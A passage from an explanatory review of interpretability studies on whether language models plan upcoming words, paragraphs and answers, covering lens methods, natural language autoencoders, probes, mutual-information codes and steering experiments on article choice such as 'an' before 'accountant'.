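lens(**h**) = softmax(W_U norm(J **h**))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens to get one matrix J per layer. The lens turns a hidden state into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. A high rank for "rabbit" means that, averaged over many texts, a state like this one would push the model towards writing "rabbit" now or later.

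Averaging the derivatives over many texts is meant to separate a concept from its use in one particular prompt. For example, in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a representation of "spider" should make "8" more likely, so derivatives from this prompt alone would partly point to "8". Across many unrelated texts, the most consistent effect of a "spider" representation is to make the word "spider" more likely, so the lens returns "spider".

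The lens doesn't show how far ahead a word will appear, because it combines effects on the current output with effects on all later ones. It also doesn't distinguish words the model will write from words it uses only to work something out. "Spider" appears in the middle layers on the prompt above, even though the model's answer is just "8".

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the lens finds by exchanging one concept for another. Every token has its own direction in the hidden state, given by a row of W_U J. To exchange "fight" for "light", they put the two directions into the columns of a matrix V and computed:

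**c** = V⁺**h**, new **h** = **h** + V(σ(**c**) − **c**)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, **c** contains the amounts of "fight" and "light" in the hidden state, and σ swaps the two amounts. Everything in **h** outside these two directions stays the same.

The test used a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." After the swap, the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme had also changed, as backward planning predicts. But this is a single example, and the swap affected every position. If the model were representing light as a general topic, that would also make "morning" more likely, without any plan to end the line on "light".

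The larger test used 50 factual prompts with an unwritten intermediate step. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". Such swaps moved the matching answer to first place in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computes the intermediate concept first and then uses it. The two swaps should take effect at the same depth if the first works only because the direction for "spider" might already contain some of "8".

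### How a lens can add content of its own

Gurnee and colleagues also compared their method, the Jacobian lens, with two older ones. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate hidden state, as if it were the final one. The tuned lens first passes the hidden state through a linear map, trained separately for each layer to match the model's final next-token prediction. The test used six sets of prompts, including one of couplets. For each prompt, the model has to compute a known word that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best on all six sets, and the tuned lens recovered almost none on the couplets.

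The tuned lens failed because it had learned to predict the next token, and the reading position in the couplets was a line break, where the next token gives no information about the rhyme. It therefore returned whitespace. In the early layers, its advantage over the logit lens in matching the model's output came almost entirely from a constant term, which is the same whatever the hidden state contains. The trained map was adding information about which tokens are likely in general, much like a frequency baseline.

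The Jacobian lens avoids this problem, but it can still suggest a forecast where there is none. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of words and read the hidden state at each comma. After only "shark", the top tokens included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When all 80 words in a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared among the top 25 tokens of some layer within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. If "whale" came later in such a list, its early appearance would look like a prediction, even though the hidden state may have represented only sea animals in general. A fair test would check whether the actual next word ranks above related words that would fit equally well.

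The lens can also return a word that the model is not using for its current task. On eight passages in languages such as Spanish, the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers to questions about the language. For example, when asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When the task was to continue the passage, the same swap had no effect, and the model went on writing fluent Spanish. The lens measures an average effect over many texts, and that effect may be absent in a particular text.

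The lens can also miss information the model uses. On eleven passages with a fixed line width, the model broke its lines in roughly the right place, which requires some count of characters, but number words were almost entirely absent from the readout. They appeared when the model had to state the length of a line or give the first letter of that number, and swapping the numbers changed the result only in those two tasks. An upcoming word could likewise affect what the model writes without appearing in the lens. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and a concept without a single-token name shows up in pieces, if at all.

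### Natural language autoencoders

A method that describes hidden states in sentences can express that a word is the likely rhyme for the next line, which a ranked list of tokens can't. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), also from Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained pairs of language models to translate hidden states into text and back. The first model, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of one token's embedding and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone.

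Both start as copies of the model under study. If *z* is the description and R(*z*) the rebuilt state, training minimises the average squared error:

L = average of ‖**h** − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained, which is 1 − L/V, where V is the average squared distance of hidden states from their mean. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions account for most of the variance in the hidden states but miss 20 to 40 percent of it.

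The two models could develop a private code that rebuilds the hidden state well but means nothing to a human reader. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The rebuilt states became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

For evidence on upcoming words, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and described the hidden state at the line break. The description mentioned a rabbit repeatedly, and Opus ended the next line with "rabbit". They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into hidden states, and the difference Δ between the two gave a steering direction, which they added at the line break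 only:

new **h** = **h** + α‖**h**‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

At a strength α of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the hidden state entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5. In that model, the autoencoder read the layer where earlier work had found the plan.

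This shows that the reconstructor can turn the word "mouse" into a direction that makes the model write "mouse". It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, since such a direction might promote "mouse" in any text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility and respond with a case in which the edit didn't name the output. The prompt said even numbers earned a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the difference made odd answers more common. This suggests the descriptions can capture something the model uses, although the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

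The descriptions also contain many false statements. The one for the carrot couplet referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text and found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

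Those checks cover only claims about text the model has already read. Claims about upcoming words have a further problem, which comes from how the verbalizer begins its training. Before reinforcement learning, it learns from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after reading the original text. Opus was instructed to list what a language model would use to predict the next tokens, including which tokens it would expect. The verbalizer therefore starts reinforcement learning with practice at guessing how a text might continue. It could suggest a rabbit from a hidden state that represented only a comic couplet about a carrot.

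The best evidence against this explanation comes from behaviour that would be hard to guess. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the language of the coming answer appeared in the descriptions well before the model began to write in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In one case, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka", the first obvious cue in the prompt. A verbalizer that was only inferring the answer's language from English text would be unlikely to pick the right one. However, five transcripts is a small sample, and a language is a much broader target than a word. The equivalent test for rhymes would use couplets where the model ends on an unexpected word, and check whether that word or the obvious one appears in the description.

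## Reading longer plans: paragraphs, answers and reasoning steps

A topic or a language is broader than a single word, so hidden states might reveal it further in advance. Researchers have tried to read the subject of the next paragraph, the length of an answer and the outcome of a chain of reasoning from hidden states before the model writes them. The main difficulty is that these properties are often easy to guess from the text so far, whether or not the model has planned anything.

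### The next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, count a model as planning a paragraph if a decoder can recover information about the paragraph before the model writes it. By the stricter definitions above, this shows only that the information is readable from the model's hidden states. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model with 28 layers, and read its hidden states at the token for the blank line between paragraphs. They had another model turn web pages into a million writing prompts, each with a title, a few topics and a rough length. Llama's answers contained about ten million paragraphs.

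They built two decoders, called ParaScopes. The first needs no training. It gives Llama a prompt containing only a start marker and a blank line, overwrites the hidden states at the blank line with those saved from the original text, and lets the model write up to 128 tokens. This is close to the transplant in *Future Lens*, except that this decoder replaces the states at every layer and its prompt has no content of its own.

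The second decoder uses SONAR, an existing network that turns a passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can turn such a vector back into text. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map W on 100,000 examples to predict the vector of the coming paragraph:

W **r** ≈ SONAR(next paragraph)

Here **r** contains the normalised outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward networks in the last 12 layers, taken at the blank line. SONAR then decodes the predicted vector into text.

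To score the results, they converted the decoded and original paragraphs into vectors with a separate model and measured the cosine similarity between them. They also had GPT-4o-mini grade each pair on a written scale. On the scale for subject, a score of 2 means the two paragraphs are about related fields, such as history and archaeology.

| Text produced from | Cosine similarity | Subject score of 2 or more |
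|---|---|---|
| An empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% |
| Transplanted hidden states | 0.43 | 43% |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 | 76% |
| The full earlier text | 0.82 | 99% |

Another baseline received the first few tokens of the real paragraph instead of the hidden states. With five tokens it reached a similarity of 0.50, so Pochinkov and colleagues describe the hidden states as about as useful as five tokens of future text. The two decoders differed on finer detail. Only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs shared details and some supporting facts with the original, compared with 15% for the transplant and 17% for the five-token baseline.

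The sample outputs help interpret these scores. For a paragraph about migraine triggers, the linear map produced repetitive text about migraine symptoms, while the transplant produced advice on sleep. Another original paragraph began "In conclusion, the concept of" and continued with "meritocracy", but the transplant produced the same opening and continued with "nothingness". The hidden states evidently contained the opening phrase, which the model was about to write anyway, but the decoder did not recover the subject. A matching opening can also inflate the similarity score because, as Pochinkov and colleagues point out, models that turn text into vectors tend to give too much weight to the first few tokens. This bias would also favour the five-token baseline.

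A more serious problem is that the five-token baseline lacks the earlier text as well as the hidden states. An article that has discussed migraines for three paragraphs will probably discuss them in the fourth. A decoder could therefore get a high subject score by reporting the current topic, even if it had no information about what comes next. A fairer baseline would train the same linear map on the SONAR vector of the previous paragraph, and comparing the two would show how much the hidden states add.

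A smaller experiment partly addresses this. Pochinkov and colleagues paired paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and applied the transplant in Google's Gemma 2 9B at positions around the break between them. Averaged over 20 pairs, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. So the hidden states at the break do more than summarise the previous paragraph. But the new topic hardly appears before the break, which suggests that the model prepares the topic only when it reaches the break. Inserting a break five tokens early raised the similarity there to 0.45, although the effect varied widely between cases.

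In a related test, the prompt asked for 50 words on cleaning a house, then 50 on either kidney disease or monster trucks. Combining layers from the two versions showed that layers 25 to 35 of 42 most influenced which topic the transplant produced. Because the prompt names the second topic, the model only has to look it up once the first paragraph ends. The hidden states then contain an instruction the model is about to follow, so the experiment doesn't show that the model chose the topic in advance.

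Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole answer from the end of the prompt. About 54% of the outlines matched the subject at least moderately, but only 24% shared even minimal detail. For an article on *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species, the decoded outline was about "small-scale dinosaurs". The subject matches are weak evidence of a plan, since the prompts supplied a title and a list of topics.

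### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, read six properties of an answer from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The two structural properties were the answer's length in tokens and the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem. The two content properties were the animal the model would introduce into a story and the option it would choose after explaining a multiple-choice question. The last two were whether the model's answer to a hard question would be correct and whether its stance on a factual claim would match the truth.

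Dong and colleagues used four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base versions. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. For the animal task, each prompt gave the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence with a new animal. They kept the four most common animals for each model, balanced their numbers, and excluded answers that named the animal in the first two words. A random guess would then be right 25% of the time.

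The probes did better than chance on all six properties. Predicted and actual lengths correlated strongly in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. Most probes also worked on a second dataset for the same task, though less well. Larger models within a family gave better results. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of the answer as soon as they have read the prompt, but they say they did not test whether the hidden states cause the properties.

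The prompt can determine a property without any plan. Dong and colleagues had the models choose the most probable token at every step, which leaves nothing to chance. If M(x) is the model's answer to prompt x and g measures some property of an answer, then:

property = g(M(x))

Each property is a function of the prompt, so a powerful enough probe could compute it even if the model had not. Sion ran into the same problem with the unchosen route. Small probes are less likely to do this, but some properties take little computation. A maths problem with more quantities usually needs more steps, and a model is more likely to get an obscure medical question wrong. In these cases a probe only has to estimate how complicated or difficult the question is.

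Testing on a second dataset does not remove this explanation, because complicated problems need more steps in both. Dong and colleagues also found that several properties became readable only in the middle or late layers, which they take as a sign of learned planning rather than simple correlations in the input. But a model also needs several layers to work out that a question is difficult. A more informative control would use hidden states from a different model that had read the same prompts. If those predicted Llama's choice of animal as well as Llama's own hidden states did, the probe would be detecting which animal the story makes likely rather than the choice Llama had made.

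Two further results are open to similar doubts. Probe accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the answer and rose towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as an overall plan, followed by local writing and then a clearer plan. However, they had added training examples cut off a few tokens before the animal or answer appeared, so the dip may partly reflect that the probes were trained on fewer examples from the middle. The models were also poor at estimating the length of their own answers when asked, and did much worse than the probes. They may be unable to report information they have, but the probes also had the advantage of training on many measured lengths.

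Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They used 1,000 story openings and also kept the four most common animals. On Llama 3 8B, one of Dong and colleagues' models, the probe reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer, which agrees with the original finding. Among the Qwen-3 models, the probe scored near 0.6 on two and below 0.5 on the others.

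They then paired each prompt with another that led to a different animal. At the last position of the first prompt, they replaced the hidden states at every layer with those from the second, and let the model write its sentence. This guaranteed that the first new token would be the one that followed the second prompt. If the probe had found the representation that decides the animal, the second prompt's animal should usually have appeared too. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and in more than 70% the animal did not change.

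This is good evidence that the hidden states at the last position don't determine the choice of animal. It is weaker evidence against a plan anywhere in the prompt, because the model could still attend to the original story at all the earlier positions. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several features help to choose the animal, an intervention would have to change all of them. The intervention worked somewhat better on Llama 3 8B than on the Qwen models, and Hanna and Ameisen tested only one of the six properties.

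They also doubt that the task requires backward planning. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" enters a garage. Many animals can be small and curious, so the model could write these words without having planned to mention a fox. This seems right, and the same applies to most of the other properties. For example, a model can begin explaining a problem without having planned how many steps the explanation will take.

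### Compressing hidden states into codes

A probe trained to predict later text may work out part of the prediction itself instead of reading it from the model's hidden states. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) therefore avoid using one in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They measure how much the hidden states before the model starts writing have in common with those at later positions. Each example contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, which makes direct measurement impractical, so they first compress each set of hidden states into a single code.

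A network called a vector-quantised autoencoder does the compression. Its encoder turns a set of hidden states into a vector **r**, and the network replaces **r** with the nearest entry **e**ₖ in a learned codebook:

code = the k that minimises ‖**r** − **e**ₖ‖²

A decoder tries to rebuild the hidden states from **e**ₖ alone, so training favours codes that preserve the main differences between examples. In the horizon experiments, the codebook had 256 entries for the whole text before writing begins and 64 for the final hidden state at each later position. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed their mutual information:

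I(A; B) = sum over all a, b of P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This is zero if the codes are independent and grows as one becomes more informative about the other. Finally, they divided each value by the largest in the same experiment, so the strongest link equals 1.

This measure solves one problem with probes. If a model always writes the same token, a probe predicts it perfectly, but the mutual information is zero because the token never varies. However, if a model counts in twos from a random number, the first hidden state determines every later one, so the mutual information can stay high at any distance without a plan. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore use it only for comparisons within an experiment, not as a direct measure of planning.

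The main experiments used small transformers trained from scratch. One set of models learned an artificial grammar, a fixed set of rules that generates sequences of 16 to 67 symbols. The models received 8 to 24 symbols and wrote the rest. The code for the given text was most informative about the first decision, and its mutual information with later decisions fell to about a fifth of that level within ten tokens. A larger model with over 300 million parameters showed the same rapid decline.

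In the other task, the model has to write a route from point 1 to point 2 through a network of numbered points. The prompt lists the connections as pairs in random order. Correct routes contain four points in the short version and six in the long one. The mutual information did not decline steadily in this task. In the short version, the hidden states before the model started writing were more informative about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

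The layout of the puzzles offers a simpler explanation. Each has exactly two correct routes, and no other connections lead to the goal, so the last point before the goal must be one of the two that the prompt pairs with "2". In the short version, by contrast, at least four connections leave the start. A code that only recorded which points are next to the goal would therefore be more informative about the second intermediate point than about the first.

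The models' accuracy is better evidence that they look ahead. In the short version, only two of the connections from the start lead to the goal, so guessing the first point would succeed at most half the time. The model with ordinary training found a complete correct route in 92% of cases, so it must usually have worked out where a connection led before writing the first point.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained models to predict several tokens at once, using extra output layers during training for up to four tokens in the grammar and two in the route task. In the grammar, this made the mutual information fall only slightly more slowly. For the route task, they also measured whether the hidden states contained information about the correct route that the model did not write. They divided the mutual information for that route by the value for a false route that never reaches the goal:

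| Training | Short: ratio | Short: accuracy | Long: ratio | Long: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

Ratios above 1 are consistent with the model keeping track of an alternative route. But only the correct routes connect to the goal, and the prompt already shows these connections. Sion's paired worlds, which removed a similar shortcut, would be a better test.

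Ustaomeroglu and colleagues find no consistent difference between the two kinds of training. That is a fair reading of the mutual information, but the accuracy on long routes suggests a difference. Two of the three full-length routes reach the goal, so a model could get up to 67% right by guessing the first point and following the route from there. A model could therefore score 60% without looking ahead, but not 85%. Training on several tokens may have taught the model to check where a route leads, even though the mutual information changed only modestly.

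The compression limits these results. In the short route task, it reduces about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes, and the error in rebuilding the hidden states is about 75% of their size. A low value can therefore mean the code has discarded the relevant information. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known mutual information, and it put the cases in the right order for every codebook size. This supports comparisons between distances, but it doesn't guarantee that codes for the route task keep the relevant information.

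### Chains of thought

Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a plan could cover thousands of tokens. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* tested for such plans at positions throughout the reasoning of two models, the open model Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that had received reinforcement learning on the test tasks. The second model wrote shorter and more regular reasoning, so the study treats it as a rough upper limit on planning.

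The probe at each layer passes a hidden state **h** through two narrow matrices, A and B, and then through the model's own unembedding matrix:

probabilities = softmax(W_U GELU((**h** + **e**_d) A) B)

GELU is a simple nonlinear function, and **e**_d specifies how many tokens ahead the probe predicts. Versions of this probe predicted the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. The 12 tasks ranged from counting puzzles and mathematics to general knowledge.

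The parity task gave the clearest result. The model receives a string of digits and must determine whether a particular digit appears an even or odd number of times. It writes out a running count, and the study measured the probability the probe assigned to the correct answer after each digit.

| Model | Two digits left | One digit left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
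| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The probe could barely read the answer until the model had counted the last digit. In another task, the model had to decide whether two points belonged to the same loop, and the probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. These null results are more convincing than most, because the same kind of probe reads the answer easily once the model has worked it out. The probe could still have missed an earlier representation in a different form. But both models scored close to chance on parity when they had to answer without written reasoning, so there is little reason to expect the answer in their hidden states at the start.

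On general knowledge questions, the probe did much better than chance within the first few tokens. The study calls this a "gist" of the answer rather than a plan, because on almost all tasks the early probe was less accurate than the model was when it answered without reasoning. That comparison slightly favours the model, which can use all its layers to answer, while the probe has only one hidden state. Still, the result suggests that the early signal is no better than a quick guess, which a model can make without having planned its reasoning.

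The early guess can still be useful. In one experiment, the model skipped the written reasoning whenever the probe was confident about the answer within the first five tokens. With the stricter of two thresholds, Qwen3-32B skipped it on about 2.8% of questions overall, including 16.2% of common-sense questions and no parity questions. Average accuracy across all tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points. The result shows that the probe's confidence distinguishes some easy questions from ones that need several steps.

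The probes were generally poor at predicting how long the reasoning would be. They did well on parity and one other task, but in both the reasoning grows with the length of the input. They failed on the task about loops, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two points rather than the size of the puzzle. This gives some support to the simpler explanation of Dong and colleagues' results on answer length, although they studied shorter answers from other models.

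Predictions of upcoming tokens followed a similar pattern. They stayed accurate further ahead mainly on tasks such as parity, where the reasoning repeats a fixed format, and lost accuracy sooner on knowledge questions. As with counting in twos, a regular format lets a probe predict several tokens ahead even if the model has no plan. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* concludes that hidden states mainly support the next steps of the reasoning. This fits the evidence well, at least for these two models and for answers they can reach only by working through the steps.

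### What "horizon" means

These studies do not give a single estimate of how far ahead models plan, because they measure distance in different units and require the decoder or probe to recover very different amounts of detail.

| Study | Distance measured in | What the method has to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Paragraphs | Similar subject and details |
| Dong and colleagues | Whole answers | One property, such as length |
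| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Tokens or points on a route | A statistical link between two codes |
| *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* | Tokens and reasoning steps | The exact token, the answer or the total length |

The five-token figure from *Parascopes* measures an amount of information, not a distance. Five tokens might name the topic of a hundred-token paragraph, or they might be "In conclusion, the concept of", which reveals very little about it. The drop to a fifth after ten tokens in the artificial grammar is relative to the strongest link in that experiment, so it doesn't mean that the model represents a fifth of the words ten tokens later. One step in a parity problem can take more than two tokens to write, so a horizon of one step may be longer than a horizon of two tokens.

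Across the studies, broad properties of later text can be read further in advance than its exact words. This could be because models plan the general content first and the wording later. It would also happen without any plan, since a text usually stays on topic for much longer than its exact words can be predicted.

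## Choosing "an" before "accountant": planning over a few words

Most studies of longer plans read the hidden states without changing them, so they could not show whether the model used the information the probes found. That use is easier to test over one or two words, because grammar can make an early word depend on a later one. English requires "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "biologist". A model writes the article first, so it can reliably choose the right one only if it already has some information about the next word.

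### From the noun to the article

Hanna and Ameisen tested this with descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The descriptions covered 108 professions and 350 other nouns. Of these 458 nouns, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". They put a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", before each description because without one the models continued with something other than an article.

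They then traced how Qwen-3 14B comes to write "an". At the word "is", features for accountants and accounting are active. These activate features that raise the score of "acc", the first piece of "accountant". Those in turn activate features that raise the score of "an", which the model then writes.

The noun features seem to represent the word "accountant" in any context, not only when the model is about to write it. The word does not appear in this prompt, so the model must have inferred it from the description.

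To choose "an" before "accountant", the model also needs the noun's first sound. Kim and Lee's classifier separated vowel sounds from consonant sounds in token embeddings. When they removed the classifier's direction and trained a new classifier on what was left, it did no better than chance in cross-validation, so the information seems to lie along that one direction. They then applied *Future Lens*, and a mapping that runs the opposite way, at the position where the model predicts the article. They report that the model forecasts the word after the article and uses that word's first sound to choose between "a" and "an". This fits the circuit in Qwen-3 14B, although Kim and Lee studied three smaller models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

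### Results by model size

Hanna and Ameisen measured recall separately for each article. Recall of "an" is the share of "an" nouns for which the model predicted "an".

| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" | Noun features active at "is" (for "an" nouns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Above 0.8 | Zero (always "a") | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | Above 0.8 | In between, rising with size | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
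| 14B | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 | Many in both cases |

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, the smaller models' accuracy on the intended noun was generally above 0.6. But the article was itself a clue, and it gave the models one more position at which to work out the noun. The feature counts suggest that the 4B and 8B models sometimes infer the noun one token too late to use it in choosing the article.

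Kim and Lee's small models did respond to sound, but their translation test was easier in one respect. The Chinese sentence already contained the invented noun, so the model did not have to infer it from a description.

### Removing and boosting the noun features

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the noun features affect the article by changing the features' activity. They used a fixed rule to select the features. Each had to be active at "is", and had to either raise the score of the noun or its first piece, or respond to the noun in five of the ten texts on which the feature was most active. They set these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article, and multiplied their activity by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

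Removing the features made "an" less likely where "an" was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither intervention had much effect where the correct article was "a". Boosting also worked on the 4B and 8B models, so they seem to have the connection from noun to article but often fail to activate the noun features enough. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of random features active at the same position. Removing these occasionally did harm, but boosting them did not help.

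The effects probably appear for "an" because "a" is the default. It is much more common in English, and the smallest models always choose it. A model with no information about the noun writes "a", which is correct for "biologist" anyway, so it needs evidence about the noun only to write "an". Similarly, with Kim and Lee's invented tokens, the models preferred "a" for a typical consonant sound more strongly than they preferred "an" for a typical vowel sound.

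This default also makes the ablation result hard to interpret alone, since any damage might push the model back to "a", whatever the removed features stood for. Boosting the features is better evidence because it moves the model away from its default, and boosting random features did not. But most random features probably have nothing to do with nouns. A stricter control would boost the features for "teacher" in the accountant prompt, which should not make "an" more likely.

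### A direct link, or a stored phrase?

The direction for "accountant" might also happen to raise the score of "an". If some other mechanism raised both articles after "is", the model would choose the right article without a separate step from noun to article. This would still satisfy the wording of Hanna and Ameisen's backward condition, because the noun's representation would cause the article. But it would be a fixed association between two words, which is not really what most people mean by planning.

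They tested this explanation by changing the noun features while holding all other features at their original activity, which leaves only the direct effect. Removing the noun features then did less harm, and multiplying them hurt about as often as it helped. Much of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, most likely the article features.

In a related test, they boosted the noun features while the model continued children's stories. The noun often appeared, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence against a direct link between the noun features and the article, and it suggests that the features influence the article only where the sentence already calls for one.

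Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single item, just as "Cal", "g" and "ary" form one name. Writing "an" would then just be the first step in writing that item. Hanna and Ameisen respond with a task in which the verb has to agree with a number. Given the prompt "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", the model should continue with "is 1". They generated 360 such examples.

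All the models predicted "are" correctly when the answer was more than one. For "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4B model scored just below chance, and the models from 8B upward made no errors. Small models could do the arithmetic, since they wrote the correct number even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". Removing the features for "1" made "is" less likely, and boosting them made it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen argue that a model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog" as one item than to store "an accountant" as one.

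That seems right, but it only partly answers the objection. "There is 1" could itself be a familiar phrase. The frozen-feature intervention also affected the verbs somewhat more than the articles, so a direct link from "1" to "is" is harder to rule out. A result about verbs also doesn't show how the model stores "an accountant".

Adding an adjective would be a better test. The article depends on the next word, so "a qualified accountant" needs "a" even though "accountant" starts with a vowel. Storing the phrase "an accountant" would push the model towards the wrong article, but predicting "qualified" would not.

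### Spanish and Chinese

The Spanish version of the task was much less successful. In "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is), the model should continue with "el pulpo" (the octopus), where the article has to match the noun's grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen tested 411 nouns. Recall of the feminine "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6. Changing the noun features had little effect, mainly because few were active. The ones they found responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. They suggest that Qwen-3 is weaker in languages other than English and Chinese.

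Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the noun determines which measure word is correct. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that needed different measure words. For each pair of sentences, they weakened the noun features of one and strengthened those of the other. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

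This is a stronger test than boosting the correct noun, because the early word has to match whichever noun the researchers insert. But ten sentences is a small sample, and the direct effect alone was about half as large as the full effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun features directly raise the measure words' scores.

The models seem to learn these agreements one at a time. Instruction tuning made Qwen-3 slightly worse at choosing articles but much better at predicting "is". Hanna and Ameisen propose that backward planning is hard to learn, so a model learns it only after it has made the easier improvements. They add that pretraining on fixed text may do little to encourage planning.

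### Steering the answer to a question

Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, and few models have them, so Maar and colleagues used their simpler averaging method. This let them test 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose 20 nouns and paired each one that takes "an" with a similar one that takes "a", such as "elephant" and "whale". For each noun, they used 13 questions to compute the steering vector and 5 to test it. For each pair, they also wrote 7 neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

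They added the steering vector at one position near the end of the question, before the model had written any of the answer. For each model they chose the layer and position that worked best. The position was usually the last word of the question, though for the Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions it was the question mark.

Steering made the target noun more common, and the articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. For example, steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made "a" more frequent and "an" less so. But the target noun appeared much less often on questions that strongly suggested the original noun than on questions that suggested the target itself. Maar and colleagues suggest that the model's plan for the answer spans several positions and layers, so changing only one of them is not enough.

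The range of models is impressive, but the design doesn't separate the effect of the noun from that of the article. Every steering vector goes from a noun that takes "a" to one that takes "an", or the reverse, so it may directly make one article more likely. If steering first changed "an" to "a", the noun could then change because "a elephant" is unlikely. Steering between two nouns that take the same article would show whether the noun can change on its own.

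Maar and colleagues address this problem in a smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B, modelled on the "is" and "are" task. One question reads "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer begins "Now there". Half of the questions have the answer 1 and half have the answer 3. These are the results of steering at the question mark:

| Direction of steering | Verb changed | Number changed |
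|---|---|---|
| From "are 3" towards "is 1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| From "is 1" towards "are 3" | 52.8% | 0.0% |

On the question about keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When Maar and colleagues added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". The change of verb alone therefore doesn't explain the change of number, which suggests that steering altered a representation of the answer. Other models would need the same control, since the larger Qwen-3 models did tend to write "1" after a wrong "is".

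The averages make the result look less general. Each answer had ten test questions, so a single question at 93% would alone give an average of 9.3%. Nearly all of the 9.4% may come from the question about keys. Steering in the other direction often changed the verb but never the number, as if the vector contained information about the verb without a plan for "3". Maar and colleagues reasonably call this evidence suggestive.

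### Searching for plans in code and verse

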